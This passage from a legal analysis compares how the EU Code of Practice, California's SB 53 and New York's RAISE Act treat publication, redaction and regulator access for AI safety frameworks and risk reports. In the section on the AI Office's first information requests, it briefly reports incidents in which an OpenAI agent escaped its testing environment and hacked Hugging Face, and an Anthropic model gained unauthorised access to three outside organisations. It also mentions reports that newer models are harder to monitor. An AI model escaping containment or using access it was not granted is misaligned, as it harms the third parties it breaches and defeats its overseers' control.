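Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. An evaluator could therefore publish a result that the company left out of its own summary. But the measure gives evaluators access to the model, not the Model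 Report, so they may never see the company's reasons for accepting a risk. Signatories also don't have to provide access to a model that is similarly safe or safer on the risk in question.

### Publication under the AI Act itself

The AI Act does not expressly require providers to publish a safety framework or a risk report. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under Article 55(1), from evaluating models to keeping them secure. A provider can carry out all four without publishing a document.

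Article 53 requires one public document, a summary of the content used to train a model, but it is not a safety document. It also requires providers to prepare technical documentation, which they give to the AI Office on request, and to give information to companies that build products on the model. In the Transparency chapter that Zacherl reproduces, signatories are only "encouraged to consider" whether to make any of this documentation public.

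The Act's limits probably explain the cautious wording of Measure 10.2. The Code describes ways to meet the Act's existing duties and can't create new ones. The drafters could include publication as a way to assess or mitigate risk under Article 55, but the Act contains no general duty of public transparency about safety.

A provider outside the Code, such as Meta, doesn't have to publish these summaries, but it must prove that it complies with the Act, as Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* reported. Under Article 55(2), the provider must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, and it can do so in private.

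The AI Office could still argue that a provider that hasn't signed the Code must publish some information in a particular case. For example, if a model had a dangerous flaw that users could avoid only if they knew about it, a public warning might be the only adequate way to mitigate the risk. That would justify requiring the warning, but not a summary of the provider's whole risk assessment. CSET suggests that the Code indicates how much rigour regulators might expect from providers that don't sign. This argument is more persuasive for testing and safeguards, which the Act requires, than for publication.

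A provider that has not signed the Code may still have to publish documents under SB 53 if it meets California's thresholds. Europeans can read those documents on the company's website, so they may learn more about a model through California law than through EU law.

### From the third draft to the final text

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) gave publication more prominence by making it a separate commitment, II.16, headed "Public transparency". Signatories would publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" where necessary to "effectively enable assessment and mitigation" of those risks.

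The necessity condition was therefore already in the March draft, but other parts of the text had changed by July. Publication became one measure within a broader commitment on documentation, and the reference to public understanding disappeared. The final text also dropped the words "effectively enable", which had suggested that publication should help other people assess and mitigate risks. Without them, a signatory can more easily argue that only its own assessment and the AI Office's matter. However, the final text is more specific about which documents a signatory must summarize, as it calls for "summarised versions" of two named documents.

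METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of how people understood the Code's third draft, on which it is mainly based. Its summary includes a commitment to "publication of framework and model reports" but doesn't mention summarizing them. This is weak evidence of what the draft required, since METR notes that nobody had reviewed the template for legal compliance with the Code.

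The chairs and vice-chairs did not publicly explain the change to this measure. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the chapter as a whole involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The Act's lack of a publication duty may have been one of those constraints.

Companies had objected to detailed documentation throughout the drafting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that such documentation could expose trade secrets and create "information hazards", meaning that the information could help someone cause harm. Its example of a possible trade secret was a description of how a model's architecture departs from standard practice. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*,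 also from the register, repeated the trade-secret objection and argued that parts of the draft went beyond the Act. Neither paper asked the drafters to weaken the commitment on public transparency, so they don't show that company lobbying caused the change.

Civil society groups complained about lost transparency as early as the third draft. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, wrote that the draft had "heavily eroded transparency provisions" and weakened requirements for outside evaluation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that providers would have to disclose only their "contact details", though this complaint concerned the general documentation rules, not the publication of risk summaries. After the final text appeared, CSET argued that the conditions in Measure 10.2 significantly reduce public scrutiny of providers' safety practices.

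The strongest accusation came from a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament. The day before the Code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that the members had sent the Commission written questions condemning "the last-minute removal of key areas" of the Code, "such as public transparency". The published Code still contains a duty to publish, so "removal" overstates the change unless the members meant provisions in a later draft that was never made public. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they also asked why the Commission had not consulted the Parliament on significant changes to the final draft when most providers had reportedly received the full text.

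## Explaining a redaction and keeping the original

The EU Code (Samwald et al.) lets signatories remove sensitive material from a public summary without explaining what they removed or why. Section 22757.12(f)(2) of California's Business and Professions Code, however, requires a developer that redacts a document to "describe the character and justification of the redaction" and to keep the unredacted information for five years. Section 1421(5)(b) of the New York State Senate text has the same rule in almost the same words.

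### What the explanation must cover

"Justification" means that the developer must give its reason for the redaction, which has to be one of the five permitted grounds. "Character" is less clear. The better reading is that the developer must tell readers what kind of information is missing, such as a test score or a supplier's name. If "character" meant only the type of redaction, such as "a trade-secret redaction", it would add nothing to the justification, and courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect.

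The explanation must appear in "any published version of the document", so a developer can't keep it on a separate page or supply it only on request. If the developer publishes the same safety framework as a web page and a PDF, both need the explanation, and so does each later revision that keeps the redaction.

The duty to describe a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", because a full description could reveal what was redacted. If a developer redacts details of an unrepaired weakness in its staff login system, for example, mentioning that system would show attackers where to look. The developer could describe the redacted text as "an unrepaired security weakness", but it could not omit the description entirely.

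How much a developer must explain depends on the concern behind the redaction. A developer that redacts a trade secret may leave out of its note whatever would help a competitor, but it can't shorten the note to avoid bad publicity. If the government had classified the existence of a joint test, even admitting that something is missing might reveal a secret. The wording would then seem to allow the developer to say nothing. Such cases should be rare, and a developer that deletes text without marking the gap runs a greater risk that the remaining text will mislead.

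### What the statutes leave open

Neither statute prescribes a format, so a developer could use black bars with footnotes, words in brackets or a list at the end. The statutes don't expressly require the developer to mark where text is missing or say how much was removed, so a reader might learn that a framework "omits certain trade secrets" without knowing whether that means one number or ten pages.

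It is also unclear whether each redaction needs its own note. Both statutes use "redaction" in the singular, which suggests that it does, but both states have general rules of interpretation under which singular words include the plural. A sensible compromise would be to let several redactions share a note if one informative description fits them all. For example, one note could cover twenty suppliers' names, but a note covering both a supplier's name and a failed safety test would be too general to tell readers much.

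The amount of detail in the explanation matters most, but the statutes set no minimum and give no example. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's office has rulemaking authority. The office could use it to require a standard form, which California's office could not do.

The statutes also do not say what happens when the reason for a redaction no longer applies, for example because the developer has fixed the weakness. The necessity test seems to apply when the developer publishes, so the developer may not have to correct a document already online, but it would have no basis for repeating the redaction in the next version.

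### How courts treat agencies that withhold records

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for fifty years under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. The leading case is *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had requested government evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The government claimed three exemptions and supported them with a sworn statement that gave little more than an official's opinion that they applied. The court could not tell whether the claims were right, so it sent the case back to the lower court.

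The court's reasoning about incentives applies well to AI developers. People who want a document can't argue effectively about text they haven't seen, and an agency loses very little by withholding too much. The court therefore required agencies to divide long documents into manageable parts and give a specific reason for each part they withhold. Lawyers call the result a Vaughn index. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Vaughn Indices*, the index must identify each document withheld, state the exemption claimed and explain how disclosure would damage the interest the exemption protects.

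Later cases tested how specific an index has to be. In the D.C. Circuit's *King v. United States Department of Justice* (1987), a biographer wanted the FBI's surveillance file on Carol King, a civil-rights lawyer who died in 1952. The FBI marked each deletion with a four-character code that referred to a catalogue of standard explanations. The court found this inadequate for the national-security deletions because the codes added little to what a reader could gather from the surrounding text. *Wiener v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, a case about files on John Lennon, rejected stock explanations that the FBI had taken from a master text and used for many requests.

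The D.C. Circuit was more lenient in *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2006). The agency had withheld over 4,000 documents about the abortion drug mifepristone and parts of almost 2,000 more, and had produced a 1,500-page index. The court allowed it to group similar documents and to repeat the statute's language, provided it linked that language to particular documents. The court also accepted that the visible part of a redacted document can help explain what is missing. But it rejected entries such as "table - main lab temp", which an outsider could not understand.

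These decisions interpret a different statute, so they don't bind a court applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They do undermine the likely excuse that a note is vague because any further detail would reveal the secret. *Vaughn* also allowed agencies to leave out details that would compromise a secret, but courts have still expected specific explanations, including from the FBI about classified files.

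Under the state AI laws, a developer must explain its redactions when it publishes, whereas an agency must provide a Vaughn index only once a requester has sued. In court, though, the records law is much stricter. According to a Department of Justice guide, the agency must justify what it withholds, and the judge decides the matter afresh. Neither AI statute assigns the burden of proof for a disputed redaction. Courts defer heavily to agencies on national security, largely because judges lack the agencies' expertise. An AI company that redacts on national security grounds would have a weaker claim to deference.

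### One paragraph in three jurisdictions

Consider an invented developer that has tested whether its new model could help untrained people to misuse biology. It includes this paragraph in its California transparency report:

> Forty volunteers without laboratory training completed a written planning exercise, twenty with the model and twenty with only a search engine. Outside experts graded the plans. Volunteers with the model scored 31% on average, and the others scored 22%. The difference was below 15 percentage points, our threshold for stronger safeguards. The model helped most with ██████ (A). To draw out its full abilities, we ██████ (B). Of the twenty volunteers who used the model, ██████ (C).

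A weak note might read:

> We have redacted some information to protect trade secrets, public safety and security.

This note repeats the statute without linking any of its grounds to a particular redaction. It doesn't describe the missing information, so a reader can't tell whether the developer removed a laboratory technique or a bad result. On the better reading of "character", the note therefore fails the test.

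A strong note would deal with each gap:

> Redaction A removes six words to protect public safety. They name the stage of the work at which the model was most useful, which would show a malicious user where to seek help. Redaction B removes about sixty words to protect a trade secret. They describe a prompting method that we developed and have not published, and competitors could copy it from the description.

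The strong note contains nothing dangerous and doesn't reveal the method. If the developer believed that even knowing one stage was especially useful would help an attacker, it could describe A as "a detail of the results" and rely on the statutory limit.

The developer would have more trouble with C. Suppose the missing words are "two produced plans that the experts rated as workable, compared with none in the other group". An honest note would describe C as the number of workable plans. The developer would have to explain how publishing that number could endanger anyone or help a competitor, and it probably couldn't. Having to write a specific note would expose the weak redaction before publication, which is one of the purposes the D.C. Circuit gives for the Vaughn index. The developer should restore the sentence.

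The developer could also rewrite its summary without that sentence, and then it would not have to include a note explaining a redaction. A developer that wants to hide an awkward result therefore has a reason to omit it instead of redacting it.

The public in New York would see the same paragraph and note, because the two states' rules for transparency reports and redactions match. This would change only if New York's office adopted a stricter format.

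In the EU, a signatory of the Code that had to publish a summary could reduce the whole paragraph to this:

> We assessed whether the model could help untrained people misuse biology and judged the risk low. The model refuses dangerous requests, and we monitor accounts for misuse.

The scores, the threshold and any mention of the outside experts are gone, with no sign that they were removed. The company would not have to explain this to the public. It might have to explain it to the AI Office, because the Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation and to provide that information on request. That duty could cover a decision about what the public needs to know, although this isn't explicit in the Code.

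### How long the developer must keep the original

| Rule | What the developer must keep | Minimum period | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The unredacted information | Five years | Not stated |
| EU Code, model documentation | Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations | Ten years | The date the model goes on the market |
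| EU Code, incident records | Information gathered to track, document and report serious incidents | Five years | The date of the documentation or of the incident, whichever is later |

The state laws do not say when the five years start, which could make a difference of several years. If a developer writes a framework in January 2027, publishes it in March 2027 and takes it down in March 2029, the five years could end in January 2032, March 2032 or March 2034. Publication is the most natural starting point, because the duty arises from redacting a published document. A cautious developer would count from the day it takes the document down, since readers could question the redaction until then.

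An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a clearer retention rule, though for a different document. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to commission an annual independent audit and keep the summary report for the life of the model plus five years. The final law contains neither the audit nor that retention period.

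The state duty also covers less than it seems to, because "unredacted information" means the text as it stood before the redaction, and perhaps only the removed words. It doesn't naturally include the test transcripts or raw scores behind the text. In the invented example, the developer would have to keep the description of its prompting method but could delete the volunteers' plans. An investigator could later check whether the note described the missing passage accurately, but not whether the experts had graded the plans correctly. If the developer had left the workable plans out of its summary without redacting anything, this rule would not require it to keep a record of them.

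The Code's ten-year rule requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of each evaluation it conducts under the Code, with the results, whether or not it published or redacted anything about them. For a model released in March 2027, the signatory must keep that record until at least March 2037.

### Penalties for a faulty redaction

Neither state law has a specific penalty for redacting too much or explaining too little. The Attorney General would have to use a general ground for a penalty. The closest is a large frontier developer's failure to publish "a compliant document", but neither statute defines "compliant".

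The simplest case is when a developer has no valid ground for redacting content the law requires. For example, a transparency report that blacks out risk assessment results to avoid embarrassment lacks required content, so it doesn't comply.

A valid redaction with a missing or useless note is a harder case. The developer could argue that the document contains everything the law requires it to publish, that the note is a separate duty with no penalty, and that courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. The stronger argument is that the statute requires the note in the published document, so a document without it doesn't comply. Both laws deem a developer compliant if it includes its transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card, but this covers only the paragraphs that list the report's contents, not the redaction rule.

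An enforcer would therefore have a good case if a developer gave no note explaining a redaction, but a much less certain one if the note only lacked detail. There is no official standard for how detailed a note must be, so the developer could plausibly say that it had described as much as the concerns behind the redaction allowed. Because penalties in both states depend on severity, a poor note on a harmless redaction should cost far less than the maximum.

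The number of violations is uncertain too. Because the penalty is for failing to publish a compliant document, ten bad notes in one report probably amount to one violation. On that basis, a developer that published three defective documents would risk up to $3 million in California and up to $7 million in New York, where the maximum rises after the first violation.

Destroying the original before the five-year retention period ends appears to carry no penalty under either Act. The penalty provisions cover faulty documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not failure to keep the original. If a document complied when the developer published it, deleting the private copy two years later doesn't obviously make it non-compliant. The Attorney General could act if the developer had promised in its framework to keep the material, and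 a court could punish a party that destroyed evidence needed for a lawsuit.

In the EU, the Code does not commit signatories to explaining what they remove. A signatory that discarded its documentation early would break a commitment in the Code and be less able to use the Code to show compliance, but the AI Act's fines are for breaches of the Act itself.

### When a redaction misleads

An enforcer can also challenge a redaction under the ban on materially false or misleading statements, because a redaction can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, discusses SB 53's rules on truthfulness and redaction under a single heading and describes the permitted redactions as narrow.

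In the invented example, the published text correctly states that the model stayed below the developer's threshold. A reader would reasonably conclude that the model gave untrained people only modest help. The missing sentence shows that two of them produced workable plans, while none of the volunteers with a search engine did. That would matter to almost anyone judging the risk, so the remaining text could well be materially misleading.

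The note can also mislead. If the developer says it removed C to protect public safety, readers will assume that C contains dangerous information and won't suspect an unfavourable result. Since the note describes part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, a court would probably treat it as a statement about catastrophic risk or its management.

An accurate note makes a redacted document less likely to mislead readers, though it doesn't make an unnecessary redaction lawful. If readers know that the developer has withheld the number of workable plans, they are less likely to treat the average score as the whole result.

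The defence for good-faith statements covers only those that were also reasonable. An honest employee who redacts a whole page without reading it acts in good faith but not reasonably. Neither statute requires a developer to record who approved each redaction and why, but a record made at the time would help it prove both good faith and reasonableness.

### Smaller frontier developers

The rules on redaction, explanation and retention apply to every frontier developer, as does the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large frontier developers face the penalties. For example, a company that has trained a frontier model but had revenue of $400 million last year would break the law by publishing an unexplained redaction, but neither Act penalizes such a company.

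This gap has little practical effect on redactions, because a smaller developer's transparency report, which a California Assembly committee called "high-level", rarely includes anything worth redacting. The gap is more serious for misleading statements, because a smaller developer could publish a false claim about its model's safety without penalty under either Act. Laws against deceptive business practices might still apply, since both Acts preserve duties under other laws.

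## Which regulators can see the unredacted text

A developer that redacts a document under either state law must keep the original, but neither law expressly gives state officials the right to read it. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code routinely give the AI Office the full text.

| Information | EU: signatories of the Code | EU: other providers | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
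|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety framework | Goes to the AI Office automatically | AI Office must ask | No filing | No filing unless the new office makes a rule |
| Full risk report on a model | Goes to the AI Office automatically | AI Office must ask for the technical documentation | No filing | No filing |
| Risk from internal use | Partly covered by the two documents above | AI Office must ask | Summary | Summary |
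| Incidents | Detailed report | Report under the AI Act | Short report | Short report |
| Ways to obtain more | Requests under the Code or the Act; access to the model | Requests under the Act; access to the model | Subpoena or lawsuit by the Attorney General | Subpoena or lawsuit by the Attorney General |

### What signatories give the AI Office

Measure 1.4 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. A signatory confirms a Framework by completing its internal approvals, which it must do at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The AI Office should therefore have the full text about a week before release.

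An unredacted Framework may still give the AI Office little detail if the company drafted it vaguely. The Code asks for some specific items, such as the company's risk tiers and the reasons for them, but otherwise asks for only a "high-level description" of its risk processes.

The Code specifies the contents of a Model Report in much more detail. Measure 7.7 requires the signatory to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, through a public link or a secure channel that the Office specifies. Neither this measure nor Measure 1.4 lets a signatory withhold trade secrets from the AI Office.

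A signatory may redact its Model Report only where national security laws that apply to it require redaction. The state laws allow national-security redactions more broadly, whether or not another law forbids disclosure. Suppose an American company tests a model's hacking ability twice, once on its own and once with a government laboratory that classifies the results. The company must give the AI Office the results of its own test, however sensitive, but may withhold the classified ones. The exception also covers non-European laws, so US secrecy rules can restrict what the AI Office learns about a model on sale in Europe. The measure doesn't expressly require the company to explain the omission.

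A company can also release a model before its Model Report is ready if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must immediately supply an interim report that explains why it accepts the risk and describes any wider changes in the risk landscape. The rest of the Model Report can follow up to 15 business days later, so people could use a model for about three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

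The Code leaves existing confidentiality duties in place, so a non-disclosure agreement could also keep an outside evaluator's report from the AI Office. The company must still provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail if they lack the capacity to provide more.

For incident reports, the Code allows redactions only to the extent that other EU law requires them, for example to protect personal data. The first report is due between two and 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Later reports must explain the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

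Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can also ask for the detailed technical records that signatories must keep, and for evidence of how they made key decisions about risk. Signatories don't have to gather that evidence in one place until the AI Office requests it.

The hypothetical developer described earlier redacted its prompting method and the number of volunteers who produced workable plans. If it had signed the Code, it would have to include both facts in its Model Report, and the AI Office could see that the published average left out the most worrying result.

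### The AI Office's powers over every provider

The AI Office also has powers that do not depend on a company signing the Code. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets them out in Articles 91 to 93, and Article 101 provides for fines.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Commission can also request information to help its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can alert it to systemic risks.

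If a company's answers are not enough to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The evaluators can then run their own tests instead of relying on the company's account.

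Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores an information request, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. A provider that redacts its answer could therefore be fined for giving an incomplete one. Trade secrecy would not excuse a refusal, because the Commission must keep what it receives confidential.

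Some limits on the Commission's power to demand documents probably carry over from competition law, where it has long had similar powers. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand existing documents, even incriminating ones, but could not force a company to admit that it had broken the law. Companies can also withhold certain communications with independent lawyers. Neither limit would normally cover a safety framework or test results.

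These powers matter most for a provider outside the Code, such as Meta, because the AI Office has to ask for its documents. A systemic-risk model's technical documentation must cover evaluation results and adversarial testing. The Commission can also demand any fuller internal risk assessment the company has written, if it needs the assessment to judge compliance.

### The first information requests

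On 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, notes that the AI Office had previously taken a very cooperative approach.

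Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty and names Article 91 as the legal basis. It describes one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and training data.

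The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", a term used in EU competition law. Under that law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a provider that does not answer also risks a fine.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent requests to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Some concerned incidents in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

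By late November, the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

As signatories of the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic already had to give the AI Office their full Frameworks and Model Reports. The AI Office still needed to question them, because a risk report written before release can't describe what the model later did. An unredacted document also contains only what the company chose to investigate and write down.

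Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that the OpenAI agent escaped during testing, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market. If the Act doesn't cover such tests, the AI Office could have trouble enforcing a request about them.

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, civil society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that it had not yet done so. They also objected that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare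 about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as those about evaluation results.

### What California's authorities receive

SB 53 does not require a developer to file its unredacted framework or transparency report with any authority, and it gives the Attorney General no express right to see them.

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, both of which can be brief. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the form for an incident report must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could meet this requirement in a paragraph, without including the root-cause analysis that the EU Code requires or the text of the model's outputs.

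The office does not receive the assessment behind an internal-use summary, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the underlying test results. If a developer reports in a summary that the risk is low, the office can ask why, but the statute doesn't require the developer to answer.

This arrangement also leaves enforcement to an official who doesn't routinely receive the filings, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the committee does not mention internal-use summaries in its account of this power. The state may therefore have only the public text of a redacted framework when the Attorney General starts to examine it.

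### The access clause in SB 1047

California's legislators had approved a more direct approach a year earlier. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to write a "safety and security protocol", similar to a safety framework. Developers would have published a redacted copy and sent it to the Attorney General, who could then have requested the unredacted version without having to sue or show any suspicion of wrongdoing.

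The bill also limited redactions more tightly than SB 53 does. A redaction had to be "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or information confidential under state or federal law. The bill had no separate ground for cybersecurity or national security, and it used the California Civil Code's definition of a trade secret, while SB 53 leaves the term undefined.

SB 1047 would also have required annual independent audits from 2026, and the Attorney General could have requested the unredacted audit report. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it. An official comparing the two documents could therefore have checked what the developer had promised and whether it had done so.

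Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces parts of his veto message, in which he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people would use them. He did not criticise the Attorney General's access to unredacted documents in those parts, so they don't show that the access clause contributed to the veto.

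SB 53 followed in 2025 as a narrower bill. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill's redaction clause already gave the Attorney General no right to see the unredacted text, so the amendments later that summer did not remove one. The committee discussed the differences between the two bills at length but did not explain this one.

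The July analysis does describe other ways in which more information would have reached someone outside the company. Amendments that the bill's author had accepted would have:

- required annual independent audits from 2030, with auditors entitled to see everything a developer had produced to comply with the law;
- required a developer to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capability;
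- kept the duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, subject to redaction.

An auditor could have read the unredacted framework, but the Attorney General would have received only a "high-level summary" of the audit. By September, legislators had dropped the audits and replaced public assessments of internal use with confidential summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said both changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

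Industry groups still objected to the confidential summaries. In a letter that the committee reproduced, they called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information from the state. The concern is reasonable because every additional copy is another that could be stolen. It is a stronger argument against automatic filing than against SB 1047's approach, which would have left the unredacted text with the developer until the Attorney General had a reason to ask for it.

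### Subpoenas and lawsuits in California

The Attorney General can still use general investigative powers. Sections 11180 and 11181 of California's Government Code allow the head of a state department to investigate matters within its jurisdiction and to subpoena documents before filing a lawsuit. The Attorney General heads the state's Department of Justice and enforces SB 53, and so should be able to subpoena an unredacted framework.

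The legal threshold for demanding information is low. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation, or just because it wants assurance that there isn't one. California's Supreme Court followed the same approach in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The demand must be reasonably specific and relevant to an inquiry that the agency has authority to make. This helps the Attorney General investigate redactions, who often has to read the redacted text to tell whether a developer removed a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

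If the developer refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Attorney General must ask a court to enforce it. The developer could then claim California's trade-secret privilege, which lets an owner withhold a secret unless doing so would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Courts can order disclosure on confidential terms, so the privilege is more likely to delay the Attorney General's access than to prevent it.

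A developer might also argue that legislators deliberately left the Attorney General without access, since they provided for access in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. This argument is weak because SB 53 preserves duties under other laws. The general subpoena power is also much older than either bill, and legislators who wanted to exempt AI developers from it would probably have said so.

Once the Attorney General sues, the office can also seek the unredacted text through civil discovery. Each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute, and the court can restrict who sees the sensitive ones. Discovery could also reach earlier drafts, raw test results and emails about why the company removed a particular sentence. A well-drafted subpoena could request the same material before a lawsuit. Either would work only if the material still exists, and SB 53 requires the developer to keep only the information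 it redacted.

These powers take more time and effort to use than a right of access on request. Under SB 1047, an official could have reviewed every large developer's full protocol each year by writing a few letters. A contested subpoena could take months and occupy a team of lawyers, so the Attorney General will probably use one after an incident, a complaint or an employee's report, rather than to check redactions routinely.

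### New York's original law and its replacement

The original RAISE Act, which New York legislators approved in June 2025, would have let the public see a redacted safety protocol and the Attorney General see the unredacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation. The rewritten law has no such clause, and the New York State Senate text gives neither the Attorney General nor the new office an express right to read an unredacted framework or transparency report.

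The new office will receive developers' incident reports in place of the Attorney General, and it will also receive internal-use summaries. MultiState says the office will receive "safety and security reports," but the enacted text doesn't require developers to send it their frameworks. New York's incident form requires the same four items as California's.

The change seems to have resulted from a broader political compromise. According to MultiState, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with that of California's law, SB 53. Hochul and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of California's wording. SB 53 had no access clause, so negotiators may have dropped New York's without anyone objecting to it specifically. MultiState gives no separate reason for its removal.

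New York connects its new office to the Attorney General more closely than California does. The office "shall consider" sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General where appropriate. It can decide not to send them, but the Attorney General, who enforces the law, is more likely to learn what the office knows.

### How New York could restore access by rule

The office could use its rulemaking power to restore much of the access that the rewrite removed. Under Section 1429 of the New York State Senate text, the office "may consider" further requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

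The better reading is that the office can adopt such a requirement if it finds that doing so serves the law's purpose. A developer could argue that the sentence lets the office consider such a requirement without letting it impose one. But the sentence would then have no effect, because the office doesn't need statutory permission to consider an idea.

Section 1429 does not specify whether developers would have to send the unredacted framework, but there are two good reasons to think the office could demand it. Anyone can already download the published version, so a duty to send that version would add little. The redaction clause also would not cover a framework sent to the office, because it would not be a published document. The office would do well to write "unredacted" into the rule to avoid a dispute.

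The rule would also have to address confidentiality, because the RAISE Act's exemption from public-records law does not mention frameworks. Developers would probably raise this in response to any proposal, and New York's general exemption for trade secrets might not cover everything they had redacted.

A framework rule would not give the office the full text of transparency reports. However, the office has broad power to consider additional reporting, and frameworks are only one example of what that can cover. Others include information about what happened after a critical safety incident, which could help fill the gaps in a short initial report. The office could therefore also ask for unredacted transparency reports, although a developer would have a somewhat better argument that legislators had not intended this.

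The biennial disclosure statement is a less promising way for the office to get the unredacted text. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", but the items that follow are only basic company details. A court would probably hesitate to let the office use a registration form to demand confidential risk assessments.

The office gains this power only when the new article takes effect. New York's administrative procedure law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule for public comment at least 60 days before adopting it, and developers would need time to comply. The office is therefore unlikely to receive unredacted frameworks under a rule in the first weeks of the regime.

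Until the office adopts such a rule, New York's Attorney General would have to rely on general powers, as in California. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law permits subpoenas in investigations of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. That could cover a developer that publishes several documents with unjustified redactions. It applies less clearly to one unjustified redaction in a single report. Even then, the Attorney General could sue under the RAISE Act and seek the unredacted text through discovery.

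## How regulators must protect what they receive

The AI Office has more detailed duties to protect developers' confidential material than regulators in California or New York. Most of these duties come from Article 78 of the AI Act. The two states' laws each cover the subject in a few sentences, mainly about public-records requests and access to internal-use summaries.

### Who must keep information confidential

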